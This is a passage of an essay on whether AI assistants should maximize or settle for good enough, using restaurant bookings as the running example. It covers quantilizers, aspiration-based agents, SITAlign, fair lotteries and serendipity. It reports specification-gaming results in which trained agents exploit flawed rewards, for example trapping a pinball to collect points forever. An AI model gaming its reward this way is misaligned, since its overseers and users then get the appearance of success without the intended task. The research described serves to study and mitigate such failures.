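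Suppose the base distribution consists of a thousand equally likely restaurant bookings, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One is a scam that takes a large deposit for a table that doesn't exist, a loss equivalent to 500 points. Fake reviews put it at the top of the list.

| Policy | Average score | Chance of the scam | Expected hidden cost | Score minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour (q = 1) | 50 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 49.5 |
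| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 95 | 1% | 5 | 90 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 99.5 | 10% | 50 | 49.5 |
| Maximizer | 100 | 100% | 500 | −400 |

With q at 0.1, the assistant gets most of the benefit of choosing well, with only a 1% chance of booking the scam. The choice has to be random, because an assistant that always booked the fiftieth restaurant on the list would be fully exposed if that one were the scam. The proof that a draw can't beat the best option still holds when options are judged by their scores, but the draw protects the user when a score is badly wrong and the assistant doesn't know which one. According to MIRI, no other strategy with the same limit on harm achieves higher expected utility.

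q = 0.1 also does well because of the particular numbers in the table. If the scam took only 5 points, a much smaller q would be better, and a developer who doesn't know the size of the hidden loss can't calculate the right value. The developer also has to choose the base distribution. If it contains only this user's past bookings, it gives restaurant E a probability of zero, and the quantilizer will never try it. If it contains the bookings of all diners in the city, it may include many places this user would hate.

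Taylor's answer to the worry that a quantilizer would hand its task to a maximizer also depends on the base distribution. If people rarely delegate to maximizers, a quantilizer will rarely do so. That may have been a safe assumption in 2015, but many diners now delegate their choice to apps that rank restaurants, so an assistant whose base distribution describes people today could easily do the same.

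MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when they face the same kind of decision repeatedly. The bound can multiply with each choice. If a harm requires one particular pair of bookings, an assistant that quantilizes each booking separately at q = 0.1 can make that pair a hundred times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. If the harm requires ten particular bookings, the factor can reach ten billion. Quantilizing a plan for the whole year would restore the limit of ten, but the assistant would then have to compare whole years of dinners.

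Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilization in three simple computer environments where the explicit reward was a flawed version of the real goal. Software trained to maximize that reward scored well while failing at the task. A car rewarded for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, and a hopping robot rewarded for leaning forward fell over. In a pinball game, the software trapped the ball between two bumpers and collected points indefinitely.

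Carey trained quantilizers on the best-scoring human demonstrations and compared them with the maximizers and with software that imitated all the demonstrations. The quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three environments, but their results against imitation were mixed. On the hopping task, a quantilizer using the top 1% of demonstrations did substantially better than imitation, while those with larger values of q gained little. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The experiments are good evidence against maximizing a badly flawed reward, but much weaker evidence for quantilizing over doing what people already do.

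Carey also shows that the guarantee depends on the kind of error. It holds when the explicit reward may omit harms but not unlimited benefits. If the score mostly underestimates how good an action is, either maximizing or imitating offers a better guarantee. Both kinds of error are plausible when choosing a restaurant, since a little-known one could easily be wonderful in ways the score misses.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A reply in the comments on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. But a rough version is easy enough for small choices. An assistant could sample a hundred restaurant bookings from a model of ordinary diners, score them and pick one of the ten best at random.

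### Aiming at a target instead of a minimum

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed another kind of agent that doesn't maximize, called an aspiration-based agent. A satisficer aims for a result of at least 85, which A meets. The simplest kind of aspiration-based agent aims for an average result of exactly 85, so it would miss its target if it always booked A.

Aiming for an average of 85 makes little sense for enjoyment. The assistant could hit that average by booking C, at 86, with probability 25/26 and D, at 60, with probability 1/26, but this would send the user to a bad dinner about twice a year just to keep the average down. A target makes more sense for quantities where more isn't better, such as how much food to order or how much of a budget to spend.

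Suppose the user wants the assistant to spend an average total of £100 on two dinners, and each dinner can cost £30 or £60. The assistant works out the range of totals each first choice allows. Starting with a £30 dinner allows £60 to £90, which is too low. Starting with a £60 dinner allows £90 to £120, which includes the target, so the assistant books the £60 dinner. To average £40 on the second dinner, it chooses a £60 dinner with probability one third and a £30 dinner otherwise. The expected total is £100, although the actual bill is always £90 or £120.

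Heitzig and colleagues prove that this method meets any achievable target on average if the agent's model of the world is correct. The guarantee does not cover individual results, and a mix of extreme actions can have a moderate average, so they make the agent prefer intermediate actions. Because the agent does not have to maximize, they were also able to add safety criteria, such as avoiding large changes to the surroundings.

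An intern supervised by Heitzig tested whether agents could learn to do this by trial and error. The results were promising in repeated bandit problems but poor in more complex settings such as small grid worlds. Early in training, the agents underestimated how much reward they would get, so they took the highest-reward actions at the start of each episode, overshot the target and then learned to avoid reward towards the end. The project later turned to agents that plan with a model they already have.

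Aiming for a target is riskier when an assistant's scores are unreliable. A maximizer only needs to know which option is best, but an agent aiming for a score of 85 needs the scores themselves to be accurate. A satisficer does too, to a lesser extent. If every score is ten points too high, the maximizer's choice doesn't change, but a satisficer with a threshold of 85 will accept restaurants that are really worth 75.

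### Thresholds for the secondary goals

Simon came to think that people usually set separate aspiration levels for separate attributes, such as the price and size of a house, rather than combining them into one score. Artinger and colleagues point out that this allows for attributes that can't make up for each other, just as a healthy liver can't make up for a failing heart. If a restaurant can't cater for the user's nut allergy, excellent food doesn't make up for that. An assistant that adds up weighted scores might still recommend the restaurant unless the weight on the allergy is very large.

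*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models with SITAlign, a method that maximizes one primary goal, such as helpfulness, while requiring other qualities, such as harmlessness, to reach a minimum. To motivate the idea, the researchers used an automatic scorer to grade answers for harmlessness from −36 to 0. The language model GPT-4 rated over 90% of answers scoring −12 or higher as harmless, so raising the score much further would gain little.

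SITAlign works while the model is writing and doesn't require retraining. At each step it takes ten candidates for the next word or word fragment. For each, it estimates how the finished answer would score on every criterion. It then favours candidates that do well on the primary goal, and gives a secondary criterion extra weight only if the answer might miss that criterion's threshold.

The researchers compared SITAlign with a leading method that maximizes a weighted combination of goals. On a dataset of safety-related questions, SITAlign met the threshold set for harmlessness and improved on that method's helpfulness result by 22.3%, measured by how often GPT-4 judged the answers at least as good as a baseline's. When the secondary goal was humour, helpfulness improved by about 10%. Raising the threshold improved the secondary quality until it levelled off, and made the answers less helpful.

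These gains partly reflect the methods' different goals. The weighted method scored higher on the secondary qualities, so SITAlign's results mostly reflect a different trade-off, which is better only if the thresholds are right. A threshold at which about nine in ten answers are harmless may be fine for mild rudeness but would be far too low for nut allergies. SITAlign's threshold also applies to an average over the answers the model might give, so an individual answer can fall short.

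SITAlign still maximizes its primary goal, so fake reviews could mislead it as easily as any other maximizer. SITAlign leaves open whether thresholds help against excessive optimization of a flawed reward. For the Friday booking, the method suggests a reasonable compromise in which the assistant first excludes restaurants that are unsafe for the user, too expensive or too far away, and then chooses the most enjoyable of the rest. Many advocates of maximizing would accept this, because it only changes how the assistant handles the user's other requirements.

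### From runaway agents to restaurant bookings

Much of this work is meant for powerful AI systems that might pursue a flawed goal to a disastrous extreme. MIRI's examples include a stock-trading system that crashes the market and a cancer-curing system that reduces cancer by giving people other fatal illnesses. Avoiding such outcomes justifies giving up a good deal of performance. A restaurant assistant can usually do no worse than book a disappointing dinner, so protection against a flawed goal may not be worth the two points a week that an equal draw among A, B and C gives up if the scores are accurate.

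Small repeated choices also let the assistant correct itself. If the user complains after the first dinner at A, the assistant can lower A's score and book B next time. The maximizer then loses 18 points once, while an assistant that keeps drawing among three good restaurants loses a little each week. Correction works only if the score responds to what went wrong, and on the Chinese video platform whose bedtime reminders backfired, the score didn't include complaints about lost sleep.

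Settling for good enough is more useful when someone is trying to raise a score. If thousands of assistants always book the top restaurant, its owner has a strong reason to buy reviews or write menus that the software will rate highly. If the assistants instead pick at random from several good restaurants, faking first place brings in fewer bookings. Restaurants would still have a reason to cheat their way into that group, but less reason to compete for first place.

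An assistant that settles for good enough also gives its developer some freedom that a maximizing assistant would not. If several options meet the user's standard, the developer could have the assistant book whichever one pays the highest commission. The assistant therefore needs a rule for choosing among acceptable options, and the user needs some way to check that rule.

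## The case for drawing lots

An assistant that will accept any of several good restaurants still has to pick one, and its developer could let commissions decide. Drawing lots would keep the developer from controlling that choice. The philosopher John Broome defends lotteries as a fair way to treat people with competing claims, because each gets a chance. The political scientist Peter Stone defends them because they keep bad reasons, such as a commission, from affecting the decision. Neither thinks a draw leads to better outcomes, so the proof that a draw can't beat the top-scoring option is no objection to their arguments.

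### A chance as second best

Broome set out his theory of claims, the reasons owed to a particular person, in papers from 1984 and 1990. Suppose a hospital has one spare kidney, and two patients need it equally and have waited equally long. Broome's argument for a draw then goes as follows:

1. Both patients have a claim to the kidney, and their claims are equally strong.
2. Fairness requires the hospital to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength, so it should treat these two patients equally.
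3. Half a kidney is useless, so the only way to give them equal results is to give the kidney to neither.
4. Wasting the kidney would cost a life, and this outweighs the gain in fairness.
5. If one patient is going to get the kidney, an equal draw at least gives both the same chance of it. Broome calls this chance a surrogate for satisfying the claim.

Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly* stresses that, for Broome, fairness only compares how people fare, so a lottery is always less fair than giving nobody the good. The example is two children who would each rather miss a Sunday outing than see the other win the draw for where to go. On Broome's theory, missing the outing would be fairer than the draw.

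Some philosophers find Broome's theory too permissive. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, imagine a man who owes 20 to one friend and 60 to another but has only 40 left. Paying them 10 and 30 is fair, but in Broome's theory it is equally fair to pay them 5 and 15 and keep the other 20. Broome would condemn keeping the money on other moral grounds. In Wintein and Heilmann's theory, fairness itself requires satisfying such claims as far as possible, and this requirement takes priority over proportion.

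When claims differ in strength, Broome's answer is a weighted lottery. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, writes the rule for a single indivisible good as

a person's chance of winning = strength of that person's claim / total strength of all claims

If one patient's claim is twice as strong as the other's, their chances are two thirds and one third.

### Keeping reasons out of the decision

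Stone's argument doesn't need chances to be worth anything. School admissions are a "classic case" for lotteries, Stone told The Irish Times' *Unthinkable*. Suppose a school has one place left and two children with equally good claims to it:

1. The good reasons for choosing one child over the other have run out.
2. An official who chooses anyway may be acting on a bad reason, perhaps without knowing it, such as a friendship with one child's parents.
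3. A lottery decides without using any reasons, so a bad one can't affect the result.
4. The school should therefore draw lots.

The obvious alternatives do worse than a lottery. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, points out that testing the children would measure their claims, which doesn't help once those claims are found to be equal. Auctioning the place would favour rich parents. Saunders was defending a real scheme in Brighton and Hove that had caused a public outcry.

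A lottery keeps bad reasons out of a decision, which Stone calls the sanitizing effect. It keeps out good reasons too, so Stone's test, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is whether the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. In *Three Arguments for Lotteries*, Stone claims that the other common arguments, from fairness, incentives and the lack of any decisive reason, all depend on this effect. The incentive argument, for example, depends on it because fake reviews can't influence a draw.

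Stone and Broome disagree about cases where one person's claim is slightly stronger. Stone thinks the stronger claim should win, so lotteries are only for ties. Broome thinks someone with a slightly weaker claim still deserves a chance.

### Claims that are nearly equal

Broome's view looks weak when one claim is much stronger than the other. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines one person who needs a medicine to survive and another who needs it to save a little finger. A weighted lottery might give the second person one chance in a thousand, and Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk with the first person's life.

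Piller replies that Broome's theory doesn't recommend a draw in such cases. Suppose two colleagues finish a shared task early and one of them can go home. If they did 51% and 49% of the work, Piller would hold a draw, because giving the first the afternoon off would take a 49% chance away from the second, while a draw risks only mild unfairness. If they did 90% and 10%, Piller wouldn't hold one, because skipping it takes away only a small chance, while holding it risks rewarding someone who did a ninth as much. Broome also wrote that lotteries are for equal or roughly equal claims.

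This defence is convincing, but it makes the weights less important than they first appear. At 51 to 49, a weighted draw is almost the same as tossing a coin.

Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, rejects the weighing. He argues that fairness in the result always comes first, and that the fairness of a draw matters only when results can't separate the options. On this view, the colleague who did 51% of the work should go home without a draw. Broome finds it hard to believe that someone whose claim becomes very slightly weaker than another's should go from an even chance to none.

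Lazenby's rule would also make lotteries very rare in software, because a program that scores claims to six decimal places will almost never find an exact tie. But if the program's errors are much larger than the gap between two scores, the scores are too imprecise to establish which claim is stronger, and even someone who agrees with Lazenby could treat the two as tied.

### Weights that nobody can measure

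James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that a fair weighted lottery is almost impossible to set up. Someone who will lose an arm without the medicine has a stronger claim than someone who will lose a finger, but nobody can say how much stronger. They argue that if fairness can't require people to do the impossible, it can't require them to set the right weights.

Sharadin answers that the lottery needs only the relative strengths of people's claims, which are sometimes obvious, as when two people will both die without the medicine. In harder cases, claims are difficult to measure, but that isn't a fault in the principle. People can't state exactly how confident they are, yet we still accept the rules of probability and use rough rules that come close to them. Sharadin adds that every theory needs the strengths of claims anyway, because sharing out money or food fairly requires them too.

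Piller suggests a way to weight a lottery when claims can be compared only roughly. In the arm and finger case, Piller would put the stronger claim's chance somewhere between about 75% and 98%. An allocator who insisted on a draw could pick a number from that range at random and use it as that claim's chance of winning.

Sharadin's answer protects Broome's theory, but a developer still has to enter a number for the strength of each claim. An assistant that hands out only indivisible things, such as tables and interviews, could avoid this problem by giving each one to the strongest claimant, which requires only ranking the claims. The difficulty of measuring claims is therefore a practical reason to reserve lotteries for close claims, where equal chances are a good enough approximation.

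### Whether fairness requires a draw at all

In *From Choice to Chance?*, Henning imagines a rescuer who can reach only one of two castaways. Many philosophers think the rescuer must toss a coin. Henning sees nothing wrong with tossing one, but doubts that the rescuer has a duty to.

Philosophers disagree about whether a chance of getting something is itself a benefit. Saunders argues that it is, because almost everyone would rather have a chance than none. Henning replies by imagining several hungry people and one tin of food. If the organizers hand out tin openers before they allocate the tin, everyone should want an opener. But those who end up with only an opener are no better off than if the winner had received the tin and an opener together. Henning argues that a chance of rescue likewise matters only because it may lead to rescue, so giving it extra value counts the same thing twice.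 Stone objects that if chances made up for going without a kidney, the loser should get a larger share of them, which is impossible.

Piller thinks that both have misread Broome. On Piller's reading, an equal draw is partly fair because it treats two patients equally in the procedure, although not in the result. The chance isn't a consolation prize, so it doesn't matter if a losing ticket is worth nothing. This answers the tin opener example, but it still assumes that fairness should equalize people's chances, which Henning could deny. Henning admits to feeling the appeal of lotteries, but suspects that it comes partly from confusing equal chances with equal opportunity.

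Henning replies to Stone that other procedures also keep out bad reasons. The rescuer could save whoever has the next birthday, or simply pick someone. If we can't trust the rescuer to pick without prejudice, we can't trust the earlier judgement that the two claims were equal either. A sexist official is likely to rate a woman's claim too low before anyone tosses a coin.

Assistants score options before they draw among them, so a lottery can remove bias only from the last step. If an assistant underrates a restaurant because its reviews are in another language, the restaurant may never reach the draw.

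For institutions, Henning prefers quotas, because an office that must save equal numbers of men and women can't favour either for long, while a coin might. An assistant sending ten diners to two equally good restaurants, A and B, could alternate and give each five, whereas a fair coin would split them evenly only about a quarter of the time. But alternating has two problems that separate random draws avoid. It requires a shared record of whose turn it is, and people can exploit it. Someone who knows that the next booking goes to B could hold back a large party until it is A's turn.

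### Errors that fall on the same people

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies Broome's theory to software that ranks people for jobs, welfare benefits and medical treatment. Organizations usually take people from the top of the ranking until the places run out. The paper argues that they should often draw lots for some of the places instead.

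One argument for drawing lots is that nobody knows exactly who deserves what. A model can estimate only how people with similar recorded features have fared. In one widely used census dataset, 95% of people have features that appear among both high and low earners. Models with similar overall accuracy can also disagree about the same person, so whether someone gets a place may depend on which model the organization happened to use.

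Jain and colleagues also worry about many organizations making the same mistake. Over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use one vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring. If employers share a ranking, all of them may reject an applicant it underrates. Early mistakes also affect later decisions. Someone who doesn't get a first job has less experience when applying for a second, so the next model may rate them even lower, this time with apparently good evidence.

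Suppose three people apply for one interview, and a model estimates how likely each is to be suitable for the job. Ruth gets 0.9, Omar 0.8 and Jean 0.3. Following Jain and colleagues' simplest case, we can use these numbers as the strengths of their claims. The weighted lottery works like this:

1. Add up the claims: 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0.
2. Divide each claim by the total. Ruth's chance is 45%, Omar's is 40% and Jean's is 15%.
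3. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. Ruth gets the interview if it is below 0.45, Omar if it is between 0.45 and 0.85, and Jean if it is higher.
4. If there is a second interview, remove the winner and repeat. If Ruth won the first, Omar's chance of the second is 0.8/1.1, or 73%, and Jean's is 27%.

Suppose three employers each have one interview to give. They all use the same estimates but draw separately. The last column shows the expected share of applicants who get no interview.

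| Rule | Ruth | Omar | Jean | Chance that the pick is suitable | Rejected by all three employers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67% |
| Weighted lottery | 45% | 40% | 15% | 77% | 33% |
| Weighted lottery, top two only | 53% | 47% | 0% | 85% | 42% |
| Equal lottery | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 30% |

The employers hold three interviews under every rule, but the lotteries spread them over more people. Drawing only between Ruth and Omar reduces total exclusion about three quarters as much as the weighted lottery does, and loses five points of suitability instead of thirteen. It also avoids Hooker's problem, since Jean's claim is much weaker than the others'.

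The benefit depends on each employer holding its own draw. If the vendor held one draw and sent every employer the same name, two of the three applicants would again get nothing.

Jain and colleagues recommend a similar compromise, a partial lottery, in which the strongest claimants get places outright and those near the cutoff enter a draw. In one simulation with places for a quarter of the applicants, giving half the places to the strongest and drawing lots for the rest lowered the expected success rate by two percentage points. With more than two decision-makers, the share of people rejected by all of them fell by over 20%.

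They also tested the idea on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The task was to select for help the quarter of jobseekers most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. Choosing those with the highest predicted risk was right about 63% of the time. Filling half the places by lottery among people near the cutoff lowered this by only 0.8 percentage points.

A more selective method lost even less accuracy. Jain and colleagues trained eleven versions of a model, each on a random half of the available training data. People whom every version placed in the top quarter got help automatically. The rest entered a draw for the remaining places, weighted by how many versions had placed them in the top quarter. With one type of model, this put 32% of the places into the draw and lowered accuracy from 64.3% to 64.1%. Drawing lots for the same share of places among people near the cutoff lowered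 it to 63.7%.

These losses are small partly because the models were poor at separating people near the cutoff. Even then, if Ruth has the highest estimate and there is no sign of bias, interviewing her is still the employer's best bet, just as A is the best bet on Friday. Jain and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they suggest that the lost performance in such cases may be an illusion. A lottery loses little when estimates are uncertain, but the reason to hold one is that it keeps the same people from bearing every mistake.

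Jain and colleagues think human inconsistency is a poor substitute for drawing lots, because human prejudice tends to concentrate bad decisions on the same groups. They limit their proposal to scarce goods, so it doesn't cover criminal verdicts. A court should decide whether each defendant is guilty, and acquitting one doesn't prevent it from acquitting another.

### Who has a claim on an assistant

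The argument applies easily to an assistant that shortlists job applicants. It also applies when several users of one service want the last table at restaurant A. These users have equal claims on the provider, and serving whoever asks first would reward those with the fastest software.

Late requests complicate such a draw. *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries* (Le Blevennec, 2023) describes two sailors who fall overboard and draw lots for the only buoy, but two more fall in before the winner gets it. A new equal-odds draw among the winner and the newcomers would give each newcomer a one-in-three chance overall, but each of the first two only one in six. Starting again with all four would equalize their chances but cancel a fair win. Le Blevennec prefers to give the earlier winner a 50% chance in the second draw and the newcomers 25% each, so that all four have a one-in-four chance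 overall. A restaurant service could do the same with requests that arrive before it confirms the table. Programmers already use this arithmetic in reservoir sampling, a way to draw fairly from a list whose length they don't know in advance.

It is less clear that restaurants have claims. Piller notes that needing something doesn't by itself create a claim on everyone who could supply it. A diner who always eats at A doesn't wrong B. But B's owner may have a claim against a company whose assistant directs thousands of diners, especially if the company invites restaurants to join on the understanding that it will treat them alike. Drawing lots could also stop assistants from crowding everyone into A, but that would be useful even if no restaurant had a claim.

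If the claim is against the company, the user shouldn't have to give up much to satisfy it. Users lose little when the assistant draws among A, B and C, but sending them to D is harder to justify.

A developer also should not use enjoyment scores as lottery weights. If we treat the scores of 90, 88, 86 and 60 as claims, restaurant D gets 19% of the bookings. If we subtract 60 from every score, the gaps between the restaurants stay the same, but D's share falls to zero. A weighted lottery needs scores with meaningful ratios, and usually only the differences between enjoyment scores are meaningful. The scores also measure how much the diner would enjoy each restaurant, which may have little to do with what the company owes the restaurant's owner.

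### Picking for one user

Most of an assistant's choices involve no competing claims. If a user can't decide between two films, neither film is owed a chance of being picked, so any case for drawing lots has to rest on the user having run out of reasons to prefer one.

In 1977, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. We choose when we have a reason to prefer one option, and we pick when we don't, as when we take one of many identical tins from a shelf. Henning uses the distinction to explain how someone in a crowded street can settle on one stranger to ask for the time. The stranger's nice shirt may trigger the pick without being a reason for it. Henning thinks we can pick this way both when our reasons are equal and when they are too different to compare.

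An assistant should treat an exact tie differently from a choice between options the user can't compare on a single scale. If two restaurants tie exactly, a free dessert at one should break the tie. But if the user is torn between a quiet dinner at a familiar place and a noisy one somewhere new, a free dessert probably won't settle the matter. That suggests the options weren't equally good and the user has no single scale for comparing them. An assistant that scores these dinners 88 and 87 has invented a ranking the user doesn't have.

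A draw would be more honest than that ranking, but so would asking the user, who may settle the question by thinking about what sort of evening they want. If the options are truly tied, though, asking just wastes the user's time.

Picking doesn't require chance either, since a single user with no preference does as well by taking the first restaurant on the list as by tossing a coin. But the developer wrote the list, and a draw prevents the developer's interests from determining the choice. Stone's argument therefore applies even when the options have no claims.

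### Whether a model's sampled output is a fair draw

Because a language model's output already varies by chance, a company might be tempted to call each booking a lottery.

Saunders has a lenient standard and thinks a lottery is fair if nobody involved has good reason to expect one result over another. A coin that has already landed under a cup meets it, and so does a biased coin if the person calling doesn't know which way it is biased. A single booking by a model whose leanings nobody has studied might also meet it. But a model leans the same way in every booking, and anyone can discover how by making the same request a thousand times. Once restaurateurs know that the model usually names A, its choice is no longer fair by this standard.

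Henning defines a lottery more strictly, as a procedure that someone has designed to produce particular probabilities, and suggests that the person using it must intend the decision to depend on chance. Sampling usually meets neither condition, since nobody sets its odds with restaurants in mind. Under the training formula from the first section, C's chance of being named is 26% with a strong drift penalty but about 2% with a weak one. Raising the temperature would even out the odds, but it would also give more bookings to D.

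Another test is whether the loser has a good reason to accept the result. After a coin toss, we can truthfully tell the loser that the same procedure could easily have made them the winner. Equal odds at some earlier time may not be enough. Suppose a company gives every restaurant a random number when it joins, and the lower number wins every tie. The draw is fair, but a restaurant with a high number will lose nearly every tie from then on. Five years later, we couldn't truthfully tell its owner that it could easily have won tonight.

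Sampling does better on this test than the old numbers, since a new request can produce a new result. A restaurant with a 26% chance could easily have won, but one with a 2% chance could not easily have won, and one missing from the model's data had no chance. Even the first restaurant's owner could fairly ask why its chance was 26% when its claim was as good as A's.

The remedy is to have the model score the restaurants and decide which are too close to rank, then have an ordinary random number generator choose among those, using odds the company has published. Telling the model to pick at random isn't enough, because its answer would come from the same learned probabilities.

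The user can also roughly check such a draw by counting bookings. If an assistant says it draws equally among A, B and C, and C pays a commission, the user can count how often it books C. A fair draw has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking C on 20 or more of 30 Fridays. But if the assistant raised C's chance from 33% to 40%, the user couldn't tell from their own bookings, and someone would have to inspect many users' records together.

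## The case for preserving serendipity and self-directed choice

A fair draw among A, B and C never sends the user to E and leaves them nothing to decide. Defenders of serendipity and self-directed choice count both as losses, even if every dinner that year is good.

Supporters of leaving room for chance and unoptimized choice make three arguments. Some say that people's tastes grow out of what they come across, so an assistant that serves their current tastes tends to keep those tastes from changing. Others say that choosing is part of what makes a life one's own. A third group values being open to things nobody controls, though this openness can conflict with choosing for oneself.

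### Tastes that grow out of what people meet

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill called for "different experiments of living" because people are fallible and can learn which ways of life are worth adopting only by trying them. He gave three reasons not to live by custom alone. A custom may rest on narrow or misread experience. It may suit most people but not a particular person. And even if it is sound and suitable, someone who follows it only because it is the custom gets no practice in recognizing or wanting what is best.

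Mill observed that a man can get a coat to fit only if it is made to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from. A good assistant removes much of the need for a wide choice by tailoring its recommendations to each person. But unlike a coat, which doesn't change its wearer's size, watching similar films can change what a viewer likes.

The philosopher Anthony Cross (2026) argues that relying too much on streaming services' recommendations makes people explore less, weakens their control over their own taste and leaves them less satisfied with art. Cross thinks the main cause is that services design their recommenders to captivate people. The recommenders offer things that are attractive and easy at first, and these gradually reshape people's tastes in ways that tie them to the service.

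Suppose E's cooking is an acquired taste. The user would enjoy the first four dinners there at 60, 70, 80 and 90 points, and every later one at 95. Compared with going to A every week, going to E loses 60 points over the first three visits but gains five points a week from the fifth visit on, which leaves the user 180 points ahead over a year. An assistant that sends the user to E once will record a 60 and is unlikely to suggest it again. The 60 correctly measures the user's present taste, but that taste would have changed with more visits. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a theoretical model in which a little randomness helps for this reason.

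A defender of maximizing can reply that the assistant's score should include future tastes, which it might predict from diners who have already got used to E. That would fix the calculation, but if people come to like whatever they eat often, the assistant could instead train the user to love D, perhaps because D pays a commission. The user might end up equally happy either way, so a rule to satisfy the user's preferences can't determine which preferences the assistant should create. Mill would answer that users should experiment for themselves.

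### Choosing as part of making a life one's own

Mill's complaint that people lose practice at choosing applies even to an assistant that never makes a mistake. Mill thought that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only when they choose, and that these abilities grow with use, as muscles do. Someone might be "guided in some good path" without using any of them, but Mill doubted that this would be much of a human life. He imagined machines in human form that could build houses, fight battles and say prayers, and thought that replacing people with them would be a considerable loss.

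This passage combines two claims that need different support. One is that choosing is good practice, which researchers could test by taking the assistant away and seeing how well its users manage. The other is that people's own way of arranging their lives is best simply because it is their own, which Mill wrote is true of anyone with a tolerable amount of common sense and experience. This second claim would still apply to someone who had nothing left to learn from choosing.

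But delegating is also a choice. A user who hands over Friday dinners to have more time for painting has arranged their own life, arguably better than someone who spends the evening reading menus. Mill's argument can allow for this, because he says people use these abilities in proportion to how much of their conduct they decide for themselves, and one dinner is a tiny part of that. An assistant that also picks the user's books, holidays, exercise and company takes over much more, even if no single request seems worth refusing. The argument is therefore weak against delegating one dinner but gets stronger as delegation spreads, so it is hard to apply for an assistant that handles each request separately.

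The ownership argument applies only when a prediction replaces a person's decision. Raicu's *On Recommendation Algorithms and What Makes Us Boring* describes a Wired reader who asked whether a music app's uncanny accuracy meant they were boring. The magazine's columnist, Meghan O'Ghieblyn, guessed that the reader's real fear was of not being free. But you can be predictable and still make your own choice, as when a friend knows exactly what you will order.

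### Openness to what nobody controls

Michael Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, objects to the "drive to mastery" of parents who would choose their children's genetic traits, even if the technology were safe and available to everyone. He doesn't think this choice would violate the child's autonomy, since children whose parents leave their genes alone don't choose their traits either. Because parents can't choose what kind of child they get, they learn what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden".

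Sandel expects people to become less humble if that openness disappears. They would also be responsible for much more, so a coach who now blames a basketball player for standing in the wrong place might one day blame the player for being too short. And successful people would find it harder to see their success as luck, though Sandel thinks luck is a large part of why they owe anything to the less fortunate.

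Only some of this applies to restaurants, since a dull dinner doesn't threaten social solidarity. The point about responsibility applies better, because once an assistant could have found a better restaurant, a disappointing evening becomes someone's mistake instead of bad luck. Sandel also accepts medicine and good teaching, so the argument is for limiting control rather than giving it up.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa extends the worry to modern life in *The Uncontrollability of the World*. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Control Everything*, Rosa describes four parts of control: making things visible, reachable, manageable and useful. A restaurant assistant does all four when it maps the city's restaurants, gets a table, fits it into the user's week and ranks the options by enjoyment. Rosa thinks that pursuing this control ends up making the world feel unresponsive.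 In his view, people thrive on resonance, in which something affects them and they respond, and nobody can produce that on demand. In a line quoted by Front Porch Republic, Rosa writes that we really experience the world only "in encountering the uncontrollable."

Christianity Today repeats two of Rosa's examples. The first is falling asleep, which gets harder the more a person tries. This example is about results, so someone who wants to maximize results could accept it and try less hard. The second is a child watching the first snow of winter. Parents in Pasadena could hire snow cannons in July, but the child wouldn't have the same experience. This example supports Rosa's argument better, because the snow could be just as pretty and the main difference is that someone ordered it.

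Still, neither writer offers much to persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with the cannons. Rosa values the uncontrollable because resonance requires it, and Sandel defends openness largely for its effects on character and society. The claim that openness is good apart from these effects rests mostly on intuition. An ordinary dinner also remains fairly uncontrolled, since an assistant that books A can't determine the diners' mood or what they say.

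Openness and self-direction can also conflict. A diner who spends an hour comparing every restaurant in town uses all the faculties Mill describes but shows little openness to the unbidden, while one who walks through the first open door shows that openness but makes little use of those faculties. Developers who want to leave room for both will need more than one method.

### How designers define and score serendipity

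Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, after a fairy tale about three princes who kept discovering things they weren't looking for "by accidents and sagacity". Sagacity matters because people benefit from an accident only if they notice what it is good for. *Serendipity by design?* (Reviglio, 2017) includes both accident and sagacity, treating serendipity as a process and as a capability people have. It proposes serendipity as a design principle for social media and eventually a goal of public policy. *Serendipity as an emerging design principle of the infosphere* (Reviglio, 2019) argues that serendipity can protect media pluralism, the public's access to a range of sources and views, when personalization would narrow what each person sees.

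Serendipity often competes with accuracy, so Reviglio's *Towards a taxonomy for designing serendipity in personalized news feeds* asks designers to balance the two and to encourage users to look for things themselves. Designers can mix personalized choices with random ones and general ones that everybody gets. The principle doesn't set the proportions, but an assistant that books a restaurant every Friday for a year might choose 40 based on the user's history, six that are popular across the city, and six at random from the full directory. The general bookings give users something to talk about with other people. The random ones reach places that neither popularity nor the user's history would suggest.

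Programmers need something they can calculate. Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context*, report that most work on recommenders calls an item serendipitous if it is both surprising and valuable to the user. A simple way to score this is

serendipity = relevance × unexpectedness

Relevance here is the expected enjoyment divided by 100. Unexpectedness is one minus the item's similarity to the closest thing in the user's history. Suppose the user has eaten only at A, and the assistant gives E the expected score of 67 from the earlier exploration example:

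| Restaurant | Relevance | Unexpectedness | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| C | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

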